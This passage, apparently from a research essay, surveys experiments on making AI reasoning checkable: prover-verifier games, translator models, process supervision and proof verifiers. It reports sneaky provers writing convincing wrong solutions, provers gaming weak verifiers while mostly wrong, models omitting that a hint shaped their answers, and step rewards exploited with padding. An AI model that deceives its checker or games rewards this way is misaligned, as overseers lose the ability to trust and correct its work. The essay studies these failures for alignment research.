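To measure legibility, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They told the contractors to evaluate the whole solution and not to solve the problem themselves. The solutions came from the initial model, from two stages of the model trained only for correctness, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and worked for at most four hours. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors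 who did no better than chance from the analysis.

The contractors became slower and less accurate when they judged solutions from the model trained only for correctness. They made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized solutions, according to OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). When the model was also trained for checkability, their accuracy and speed improved over the training rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the initial model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the initial model.

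The model trained to be both correct and checkable still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee later summarized the results as 60 percent accuracy compared with 80 percent. OpenAI said the checkable model achieved half the improvement that training for correctness alone produced. If both descriptions are accurate, the initial model solved about 40 percent of the problems.

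The choice of problems may have affected the human results. In each round, the researchers excluded the roughly one third of problems on which a model's 128 attempts were all right or all wrong. The problems that a very accurate model still gets wrong are probably harder than average, which could explain some of the contractors' extra errors on the correctness-only solutions. Harder problems can't easily explain the improvement during checkability training, because that prover was also becoming more accurate.

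On one of OpenAI's sample problems, checkability training changed only the presentation of the solution. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The initial model multiplied 3 by 3 and 9 by 5 in two short lines to get the father's age, 45. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover did the same two multiplications and reached the same answer, but it restated each fact before using it.

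### Errors that convince the verifier

The sneaky prover's mistakes became less obvious over the rounds. In a first-round solution to the same problem, it correctly found that Shawna was 9 and then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, got 15 for Shawna's age, and correctly calculated from that age that her father was 75. Checking only the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion became more valid over the rounds, while the worst portion stayed clearly flawed.

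The paper's abstract reports that people also became worse at catching the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from an earlier pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or practice could have changed their accuracy, and fatigue alone could explain the decline. The main study avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random, but its incorrect solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes. It is therefore good evidence that people could tell that model's right answers from its wrong ones, but little evidence about whether they would reject a solution written to deceive them.

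The evidence that the verifier became more robust is stronger. The researchers trained new provers solely to attack it, using three different rewards, and these provers needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks for as long as the researchers ran them. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round four. The researchers note that other kinds of attack might still work.

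In another experiment, the reward was the verifier's score alone, with no assigned roles and no credit for a correct answer. Within a round, the prover could eventually learn to score well while getting more than 80 percent of the training problems wrong. Its solutions were then like program D in the earlier example, which is worthless but usually accepted. The researchers added these solutions to the next verifier's training data, and this collapse generally took longer to occur in later rounds. With some verifiers, it did not occur within the 8,000 steps allowed. This fix still required an answer key to teach the verifier which convincing solutions were wrong. The pilot study found no significant improvement in people's judgments of the solutions from this experiment, but it had the same flaws as before.

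### How weak the verifier should be

Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with repeated statements that it would define useful concepts and ended with an answer of $385. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check the work at all.

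A verifier as large as the prover caused a different problem. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Another possible reason is that a capable verifier can check a solution that leaves out steps a person would need. In both cases, the researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

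These results leave it unclear how the method would carry over to more capable systems. The small verifier was useful because solutions that were easier for it to check were also easier for people to check, but the experiments tested this on only one relatively easy dataset of grade-school mathematics. On harder problems, a verifier strong enough to check the solutions might not need them to be readable by people.

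### What the lost accuracy measures

Kirchner and colleagues took the idea of a tax from Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Leike, who also worked on the OpenAI paper, separates the extra effort and delay of aligning a model from a *performance tax*, the drop in the model's score on some capability compared with an unaligned model. He suggests expressing this tax as the extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to recover the lost score. If it always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent.

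The OpenAI experiment did not measure the tax this way, but its results allow a rough estimate. If each attempt had an independent 60 percent chance of success and the verifier always found any correct solution, two attempts would solve 84 percent of the problems, more than the 80 percent solved by the model trained only for correctness. In practice, the model would probably need more attempts, because its attempts at the same problem often succeed or fail together, as the many problems with 128 identical outcomes show, and real verifiers make mistakes. Leike thinks that even a 10 percent tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, whereas a system doing alignment research might be worth using at 10 or even 100 times the cost.

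Each word problem in this dataset has one right answer, so the prover couldn't give up a slightly better answer for one that was easier to explain. The 20-point gap, whichever unit is used, comes from wrong answers replacing right ones. Insertion sort, by contrast, can be slower than Timsort but still sorts correctly. The experiment therefore shows that training for checkability can change solutions, but not that the right answers were too hard to explain to the verifier.

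A more likely explanation is that the prover had less freedom to reason as it wrote. A language model writes step by step and can use what it has already written to work out what comes next. In the experiment, the same text also had to persuade the verifier. The model trained only for correctness often solved a problem several ways, which may have helped it catch mistakes. If the verifier gave lower scores to such repetition, checkability training would have discouraged it, and the prover would have made more mistakes even on problems whose solutions were easy to explain.

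Kirchner and colleagues say that training the chain of thought to be legible may have limited accuracy, and that their estimate of the trade-off may be too pessimistic. They say a second model could instead turn the working into a readable justification. Kim and Lee likewise suggest that the lack of private reasoning before the written proof may have been another main cause of the tax.

Other features of the experiment may have contributed to the 20-point gap. The prover spent half of its training in the sneaky role, and its accuracy in the helpful role tended to fall toward the end of each round, possibly because both roles shared the same weights. The human study used the final version from each round, after any such fall. Each round of the main run stopped when the sneaky solutions became as convincing as the correct ones, while the correctness-only model trained for a set number of steps.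 The experiment can't separate the effects of the possible causes.

### Rewarding a single language

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a much simpler reward for readability. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with rewards for correct answers and for a format that separated its reasoning from its answer. The researchers did not constrain the content of the reasoning because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

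For the released model, R1, the team added a language-consistency reward:

words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

If a chain of thought for an English question contains 1,000 words and 200 of them are Chinese, it earns 0.8. The researchers added this number to the rest of the reward. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Then, unlike under OpenAI's reward, a wrong answer could never earn a higher total than a correct one. The two would tie only if the correct answer was reached entirely in the wrong language and the wrong answer entirely in the right one.

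The language score can still strongly influence training. The algorithm generates 16 attempts at each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If all 16 answers are correct and in the right format, their rewards differ only in the language score. The division then magnifies small differences in that score, and the model learns from that question only to use more of the target language.

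The paper reports that the language-consistency reward slightly reduced performance, based on an ablation, an experiment that compares training with and without one component. The ablation also appears in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*. The researchers used a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on R1's training data. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With the reward, its language consistency remained stable, and it performed comparably on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark.

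The scores of the full-size models can't confirm this drop in performance. After the first stage of reinforcement learning that used the language reward, the model scored lower than R1-Zero on AIME (74.0 percent versus 77.9) but higher on Codeforces, a programming competition site (a rating of 1687 versus 1444). That model had also started from examples of readable reasoning, which R1-Zero had not, so the differences can't be attributed to the language reward.

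The reward is based on word counts, not the reasoning steps, so in principle a model could satisfy it by writing the same derivation in one language. If the slight loss in coding is real, though, the reward affected some of the model's programs as well as the language of its reasoning. It may have led the model to different derivations, or made the model more likely to make mistakes while carrying out the same ones, for example if some steps are easier for it in Chinese. Comparing the steps of both versions on the same problems could help distinguish these explanations, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports only benchmark performance and language consistency for the ablation.

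## Experiments that separate solving from explaining

In the OpenAI and DeepSeek experiments, a single model had to both find the answer and make its text readable. Kim and Lee divided the work between two models. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it so that later training couldn't change it. A translator then rewrote each solution for a small verifier and had to end with the solver's answer. If the translator always does this, the system is exactly as accurate as the solver.

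Kim and Lee call a translator with this property *faithful*. *Answer match* is a less confusing name for the property, because a translator can keep an answer while replacing all the reasoning that produced it.

### A game with a fixed solver

Let s(x) be the solver's solution to a problem x, let τ(s(x)) be the translation, and let v(x, z) be the score between 0 and 1 that the verifier gives a solution z. Kim and Lee want three conditions to hold:

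- Answer match: for every problem x, τ(s(x)) has the same final answer as s(x).
- Completeness: for every problem x, if the answer in τ(s(x)) is correct, then v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every solution z′ with a wrong answer, v(x, z′) = 0.

The "if" in the completeness condition allows the solver to make mistakes. Under OpenAI's stricter definition, a translator that must keep the solver's answers could succeed only if the solver were perfect.

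As in OpenAI's game, a sneaky player argues for wrong answers. Kim and Lee give this player the correct answer, so it knows which answer to avoid without solving the problem. Their theorem rests on assumptions similar to those of OpenAI's theorem, but the translator always gets a higher reward for keeping the solver's answer than for changing it. The game is then in equilibrium exactly when all three conditions hold.

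The proof also resembles OpenAI's, but adds that a translator that changed one of the solver's answers would get a higher reward by changing it back. This holds even when the solver is wrong, so at equilibrium the translator defends the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it.

The theorem rules out a legibility tax by design, because the translator cannot gain by giving a different answer. Neither this theorem nor OpenAI's proves that the working will be readable.

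### Rewards when the solver is wrong

Rewarding a translator for convincing the verifier encourages it to write persuasive arguments for the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee tried to remove this incentive during training. The translator writes four translations of each solver solution, and the researchers convert the verifier scores to standard deviations above or below the average of the four. A translation gets a reward of −2 if it changes the answer or scores at or below the average. Otherwise, its reward is its converted score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

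The invented scores below show the effect on four translations that all keep the solver's answer.

| Verifier score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| +1.4 | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| −0.6 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

With these settings, the reversal only partly works. When the solver is wrong, the mildly convincing translation earns the highest reward, but even the most convincing one earns more than either unconvincing one. This holds for any set of scores, because one of four values can't be more than about 1.73 standard deviations above their average, and the penalty for an unconvincing translation is 2. The translator is therefore still partly rewarded for making wrong answers look plausible. The solver was probably wrong less often in training than in testing, since Kim and Lee trained it on the same 8,000 problems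 they later used for the translator.

### What the accuracy figures compare

The solver and the translator started from Llama-2-7B-chat, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. After eight rounds of training, Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 grade-school mathematics problems. The untrained model solved 9.6 percent of them, and the trained solver solved 57.0 percent. The translated solutions were correct for 56.9 percent, one problem fewer, and the translator's answer matched the solver's in 99.8 percent of cases. A single model trained as in OpenAI's experiment solved 22.3 percent.

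The near-perfect match is less impressive given that the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. But the match does confirm that training the translator to convince a verifier didn't lead it to change the answer.

The gap of almost 35 points between the solver and the single model probably overstates the advantage of using two models. OpenAI's gap was about 20 points. Kim and Lee's version differed from OpenAI's in its models, training algorithm and prompts, and it gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They also stopped it after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one.

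The single model also had no private space to reason before writing its proof, whereas the two-model system could use the solver's rough work. Kim and Lee suggest letting the single model reason first. If that recovered most of the lost accuracy, the benefit would come from writing two texts, the rough work and the proof, and one model could write both. Current reasoning models already write a chain of thought before their answer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much accuracy they would lose by making their outputs easier to check.

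A translator replaces some of the loss in accuracy with extra computation. It is as large as the solver and may write just as much, so producing a translated solution could take about twice as much computation as producing the solution alone. In the units Leike proposed, that is a tax of up to about 100 percent, though the translator would need to run only on answers that somebody wants to check.

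It is also uncertain whether the translations were easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not test them on people. The sneaky translator needed more training to produce convincing errors in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier was becoming harder to fool. Kim and Lee read samples and judged that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. They saw little improvement when they tried a verifier a third the size.

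### What a matching answer leaves open

In one published sample, training made the translation worse. The problem is to find how many books people borrowed from a library over two days, if they borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver calculated 126 for today, added 42, and answered 168. Before its own training, the translator included that addition. After eight rounds, it calculated 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

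The sneaky translator's final version contains the same calculation and gives 126 as the answer. Someone who checked only whether the answer followed from the working would prefer the wrong solution. To reject it, the reader has to go back to the question, notice the words "in total", and do the missing addition. This is a single example, but it shows that a translation can have a matching answer and correct calculation and still leave out the step the overseer most needs.

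A translator can also add reasoning that the solver never used. Kim and Lee's prompt instructs it to follow the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score. If the solver reached a correct answer by a lucky guess, the translator would maximize its reward by supplying a proper proof, which would be a real improvement for someone who needs the answer. If the solver was wrong, a similar effort would rationalize a wrong answer. The solver got about 440 of the 1,024 test problems wrong, so the translator had to argue clearly for hundreds of false answers, and the system's safety depended entirely on the verifier rejecting them.

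Even a correct translation can leave out information that someone monitoring the solver's motives needs. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight models a misleading hint and compared their private reasoning with the answers they showed to users. When the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer did not mention it 55.4 percent of the time. The same model wrote both texts in that study. A separate translator rewarded for convincing a verifier would have even less reason to keep an admission that the solver had followed a hint. A monitor should therefore read the solver's original output, even if a user only needs the translation.

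A translator could do less harm if it were allowed to reject a flawed solution. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system in which one model solves a problem and another rewrites the solution as a series of small changes to a list of established facts. Each change must be justified by a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem, and other models check each change separately. If the rewriting model finds a false claim or a leap it can't justify, it can send the problem back for a new answer. After a limited number of attempts, the system declines to answer.

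The solver alone correctly answered 155 of 185 expert-level questions. The system certified answers to 105 questions, and 96 of those matched the answer key. The solver had been right on 58 of the 80 questions the system declined. The system thus withheld more than a third of the solver's correct answers, a loss of completeness that would not show up in a comparison of accuracy on the certified answers.

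Models that gave each solution an overall confidence score did just as well when Saldivar and Slivinski accepted their 105 most confident verdicts, with 97 and 98 correct. The rewritten format did help catch planted errors. Of 95 flawed proofs, checking each change caught 90 and judging the proof as a whole caught 79. Most of the difference came from the 32 hidden assumptions, of which the first method caught 29 and the second caught 20. Some errors can survive any such rewriting. If the rewritten problem has "at least" where the original had "at most", every later step may still be valid. The system therefore checks the opening list of facts against the question, but a subtle misreading can pass that check too.

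### Reasoning that other models can continue

Another way to separate the two goals is to keep one model but train its reasoning and its answers differently. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REMUL. A speaker model writes its reasoning and an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its lines, and three listener models each continue every fragment to an answer without seeing the speaker's. The speaker earns a point each time a listener reaches the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct, for up to nine points per question.

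The experiment used two speakers, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, trained on 1,250 questions and tested on four sets of logic and reasoning problems. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, averaged over the four sets.

| Training | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 51.5 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1 | 49.3 |
| Agreement and correctness in one reward | 49.8 | 50.6 |
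| Agreement first, then answers (REMUL) | 53.0 | 53.0 |

Training only for agreement lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on Qwen3-14B and 2.2 points on Phi-4 compared with the untrained models. The legibility tax, measured against the models trained only for correctness, was 5.9 and 5.3 points, respectively.

Combining the two goals in one reward left both models less accurate than before training. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that the two signals interfered and the correctness part of the reward stopped rising. The weights may have contributed, since a correct answer adds three points in their formula, while agreement can add nine. A wrong answer that every listener reached would earn more than a correct answer that only a few reached.

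REMUL instead trains the speaker for agreement first, then trains a small set of additional weights on the correct final answers, ignoring the reasoning text when calculating the error. This reduced the tax to 1.0 point on Qwen3-14B and 1.6 on Phi-4. The main comparison doesn't include a model that received only the answer training, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from separating the goals and how much from a different way of teaching correct answers.

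Training the answers separately could have made them depend less on the written reasoning. To test this, the researchers inserted mistakes into Qwen3-14B's reasoning and measured how much its accuracy fell. The average score, which is higher when answers depend more on the reasoning, was 0.697 before training, 0.739 after training for agreement, and 0.728 after the answer training, so most of the gain remained. REMUL also made the models more likely to acknowledge that a user's hint had changed their answer, by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

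Unlike Kim and Lee's translator, this training changed the solutions. The models gave different answers to some questions, and Qwen3-14B's reasoning contained fewer reversals such as "wait" or "hold on". An automated rating of how easy the reasoning was to follow rose only from about 93 to 94 out of 100.

The experiment also provides little evidence about weak overseers, because all three listeners had about 14 billion parameters, like the speakers. A listener that size can fill in a missing step that a smaller model or a person might not be able to. It may also reach the speaker's answer because it would have solved the problem that way anyway, or because it makes the same mistakes. Using different kinds of listener reduces this last risk. When the researchers replaced the mixed group with three copies of the speaker, the model's openness about hints improved less.

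### Rewriting a program

When the task is to write a program, the translator would rewrite the program the user needs, whereas in an arithmetic problem the user needs only the answer. If the developer runs the rewritten program, it may behave differently from the original. If the developer runs the original, the reviewer has approved code that never runs. In both cases, the approval is only as reliable as the evidence that the two programs are equivalent.

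For programs, the counterpart of answer match is giving the same output on every possible input. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, so developers usually rely on tests. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and told them to return the original if they could not change it safely. They ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. Depending on the model, between 19 and 35 percent of the rewritten programs gave a different output on at least one input. Simplifying a program changed its behavior about as often as trying to speed it up. The programs' existing tests missed about a fifth of these changes in behavior.

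Most of those models are now old, and better ones make fewer mistakes, but pushing harder for readable code can increase the risk. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an AI agent improve the maintainability of 24,620 competition programs, once using its own judgment and once with a tool that scored the code and listed its problems. Without the tool, the agent mostly made small edits such as renaming variables, which change only the presentation. With the tool, it moved blocks of code into new functions much more often, and in Java these moves rose from 6 to 45 percent of its edits.

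The score improved far more often with the tool, but the share of programs that passed all their tests fell by 2.3 percentage points in C++, 3.7 in Python and 8.6 in Java. The agent could not see the tests, so a developer with good tests could catch many of these failures. Hagatulah and colleagues counted a rewrite as successful only if it improved the score and passed the tests, and the tool still produced more successful rewrites. For an overseer who only wants to understand a working program, the extra failures matter more than the extra improvements.

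How reliably current agents preserve a program's behavior depends on the task. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked six systems, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to make existing software faster without changing what it did. When the agents edited the code in its original language, 86.5 percent of their attempts passed every functional test, compared with 32.6 percent when they rewrote whole packages in another language.

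A program can pass every functional test and still be a worse solution. In 208 of the 774 attempts that passed, the new program was slower than the original, although the agents were trying to make it faster. One rewritten image parser took about thirty times as long. These results show why comparing outputs isn't enough, though they don't predict how often a translator aiming for readability would slow a program down. Insertion sort and Timsort return the same list for every input, so a translator that replaced Timsort with insertion sort would match every output despite making the kind of change users wanted to avoid. The check also has to cover running time, memory use, and anything else that users rely on.

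### Where a checker can guarantee the match

Formal mathematics is a more favorable case. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program checks whether a proof establishes a given statement. Mathematicians who use a theorem rely on its statement, so a translator can change the proof freely as long as the statement stays the same and Lean accepts the new proof.

In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to shorten proofs written by other AI systems. On a set of competition problems, repeated shortening reduced the average proof from 334 to 75 tokens. In one test, 63.2 percent of the attempted simplifications were valid on that set, and only 26.8 percent were valid on a harder set of university-level problems. Lean rejected the rest, so the failures used computing time but never replaced a valid proof with an invalid one. This made the model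 safer to use than the translators in the code experiments, even though it was much less reliable.

Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, apply the same rule more strictly. Their system keeps a new proof only if the statement is unchanged, every required version of Lean accepts the proof, and a combined score for length, checking effort and compatibility improves. The final proofs of all 60 theorems in their test passed on every required version.

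Neither study tested whether people found the new proofs easier to understand. A short proof can be harder to follow than a long one if it leaves the difficult part to an automatic search. Lean guarantees that the translation preserves the solution, but not that the new presentation helps a reader.

### Explaining a plan without changing it

Plans are more like programs than theorems, since people carry out the actions the overseer approves. Two plans can reach the same goal and differ in cost, risk and side effects. In Chakraborti and colleagues' demonstration, a robot searching a building could go through a collapsed wall or clear rubble from a corridor. A translator that had to preserve only the destination could swap one route for the other.

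A translator that has to preserve every action can still help by explaining the facts that make the plan a good one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a way to search for such an explanation by changing one fact at a time in the observer's picture of the task. The commander can then check each fact, for instance by asking for a photograph of the gap in the wall. However, the method starts from the plan that is best according to the robot's information. If the robot wrongly believes that the gap is safe, a complete explanation will make the commander's map match the robot's, and the dangerous route will look best to both.

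## Experiments that reward steps and plans

A translator works on a finished solution, whereas process supervision acts while the solver is still learning which solutions to write. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. The result, 1/4, is correct, so an outcome reward would reinforce the method. If the overseer also scores the steps, the solver loses reward for crossing out the sixes and has to find a valid way to reach 1/4.

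The same pressure can also remove correct solutions. An overseer may reject a valid step they can't follow, and the model may find no other route to the answer. Process supervision can therefore raise or lower a model's accuracy.

The effect also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Using them as a training reward changes the solutions the solver writes, while using them only to choose among finished solutions does not.

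### Right answers with wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step according to human raters. In one such solution, the model correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote in an earlier step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

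The outcome-based model started from five worked examples, then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-based model learned to imitate human-written solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem. The researchers picked one by majority vote or with a *reward model*, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. They trained one reward model on final answers and another on human judgments of the steps. The table gives errors in percent.

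| Training of the solver | Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Correct answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written steps | Answer-trained reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written steps | Step-trained reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

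Learning from human-written steps barely changed how many answers were right, but it cut trace error, the share of right answers reached by faulty reasoning, from 19.8 percent to 11.4 percent. The size of that drop is uncertain because the raters checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The two figures would be 7.9 and 4.8 percent if both raters had to object, and 31.7 and 18.0 percent if one objection were enough.

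The reward model trained only on final answers was nearly as good at filtering out faulty reasoning as the one trained on steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched its own answer-based training labels only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses this effect. Its verifier must judge every step before judging the whole solution, but is rewarded only for the overall verdict.

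They also used the reward models to train the solver further. With the step-based model, they had the solver write 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from it. They then trained the solver on the finished solutions. This reduced the share of problems for which the solver's most likely solution was wrong from 41.1 to 34.4 percent. Choosing among 96 solutions reduced the error much more, to 14.1 percent without this training and 12.9 percent with it.

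Training with the answer-based reward model gave a slightly better solver, which was wrong 31.2 percent of the time on a single attempt. The gap of about three points resembles a legibility tax, but it nearly disappeared when the researchers chose among 96 solutions (12.9 versus 12.7 percent). Scarce labels could also explain the gap, because the step-based reward model had learned from only 1,560 human-labeled solutions.

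### The claim of a negative tax

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used far more labels and harder problems. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A generator based on GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model trained on the step labels chose one, which had the correct answer for 78.2 percent of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the step-trained reward model chose a correct answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for majority voting.

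The step-trained model scores a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, so solutions with few steps and no doubtful steps score highest. The main comparison was unfair because the two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated it with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of the human labelers. Step labels again worked better at every dataset size.

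Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has "a negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method is also the more capable one. But the generator stayed the same, and the reward models could only choose among solutions it had already written. In terms of the earlier selection model, the step labels made acceptance a better guide to value without changing the candidates. The experiment shows that someone who checks the steps can choose better solutions. The researchers did not test whether training a solver to satisfy that person would make the solver better, a question they deliberately left for later.

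Theory gives no general reason to expect rewarding steps to work better than rewarding outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps, if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. But a polynomial factor can still mean a lot more data, and developers are limited to the algorithms that exist.

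Experiments that do train the solver have found both gains and losses. Mang and colleagues studied a small, four-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers. Its solutions often contained what they call Miracle Steps, where the correct expression appears without any derivation. When they made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83 percent of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63 percent for other kinds of faulty solution. They think the model had probably memorized many of these answers.

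They then rewarded the whole line of reasoning according to a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each problem. Miracle Steps became 71 percent less common. On the 2024 AIME competition, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent. The gap between that share and the share with at least one right answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 points. If the gaps and shares come from the same attempts, the share with a right answer also rose, from about 58 to 84 percent, so removing the lucky solutions didn't lower accuracy. Part of the gain may come from the rubrics, which give the model more information about each problem than an answer key does.

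*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a likely reason for such gains. In 1,000 solutions from an eight-billion-parameter model, 18.2 percent of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9 percent of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. An outcome reward reinforces those wrong steps and discourages those right ones.

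A badly designed step reward can be worse. When Xie and colleagues combined the rubric into one overall score, the model learned to raise the score by repeatedly rewriting and rechecking its work. It did this in 48.1 percent of its attempts at the 2025 AIME problems, often without finishing. They then credited each step separately and stopped the rubric from affecting the part of the reward that depends on the answer. The repetition fell to 26.5 percent of attempts, and the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5 to 46.7 percent. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 3.57 points higher than with the overall score.

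*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that rewarding a video-editing agent for good intermediate steps, as well as for its final result, helped or hurt depending on the training schedule. When the weight on the step reward stayed constant, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, and 44.1 percent of its attempts ran out of room before it delivered a result, compared with 0.3 percent for an agent rewarded only for outcomes. When the researchers reduced the weight to zero partway through training, the agent scored slightly higher than the outcome-only agent on three kinds of task (0.568 versus 0.559). On a fourth kind, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for the outcome-only agent.

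A negative tax is therefore possible, but only if the solver can't earn step rewards without making progress. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates step-based reward models as easier to exploit than outcome-based ones, because a solver can add wordy steps that accomplish nothing.

### A proof writer and its checker

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so a grader has to judge its steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, using a second model's verdicts as the reward. The second model, called the verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

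To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's. A verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 therefore got full reward even if it had invented the faults it listed. A solver that tried to fix those faults would learn nothing useful.

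The team therefore added *meta-verification*, a second check of whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded some of the verifier's critiques, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing faults lowered the reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied those quality grades, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that the meta-verifier overrates.

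The proof generator writes a proof and then a critique of it, in the same form as the verifier's. Provided that the format is right, its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (meta-verifier's grade for the self-critique)

The next table shows what this formula pays if the meta-verifier gives the self-critique full marks.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
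|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

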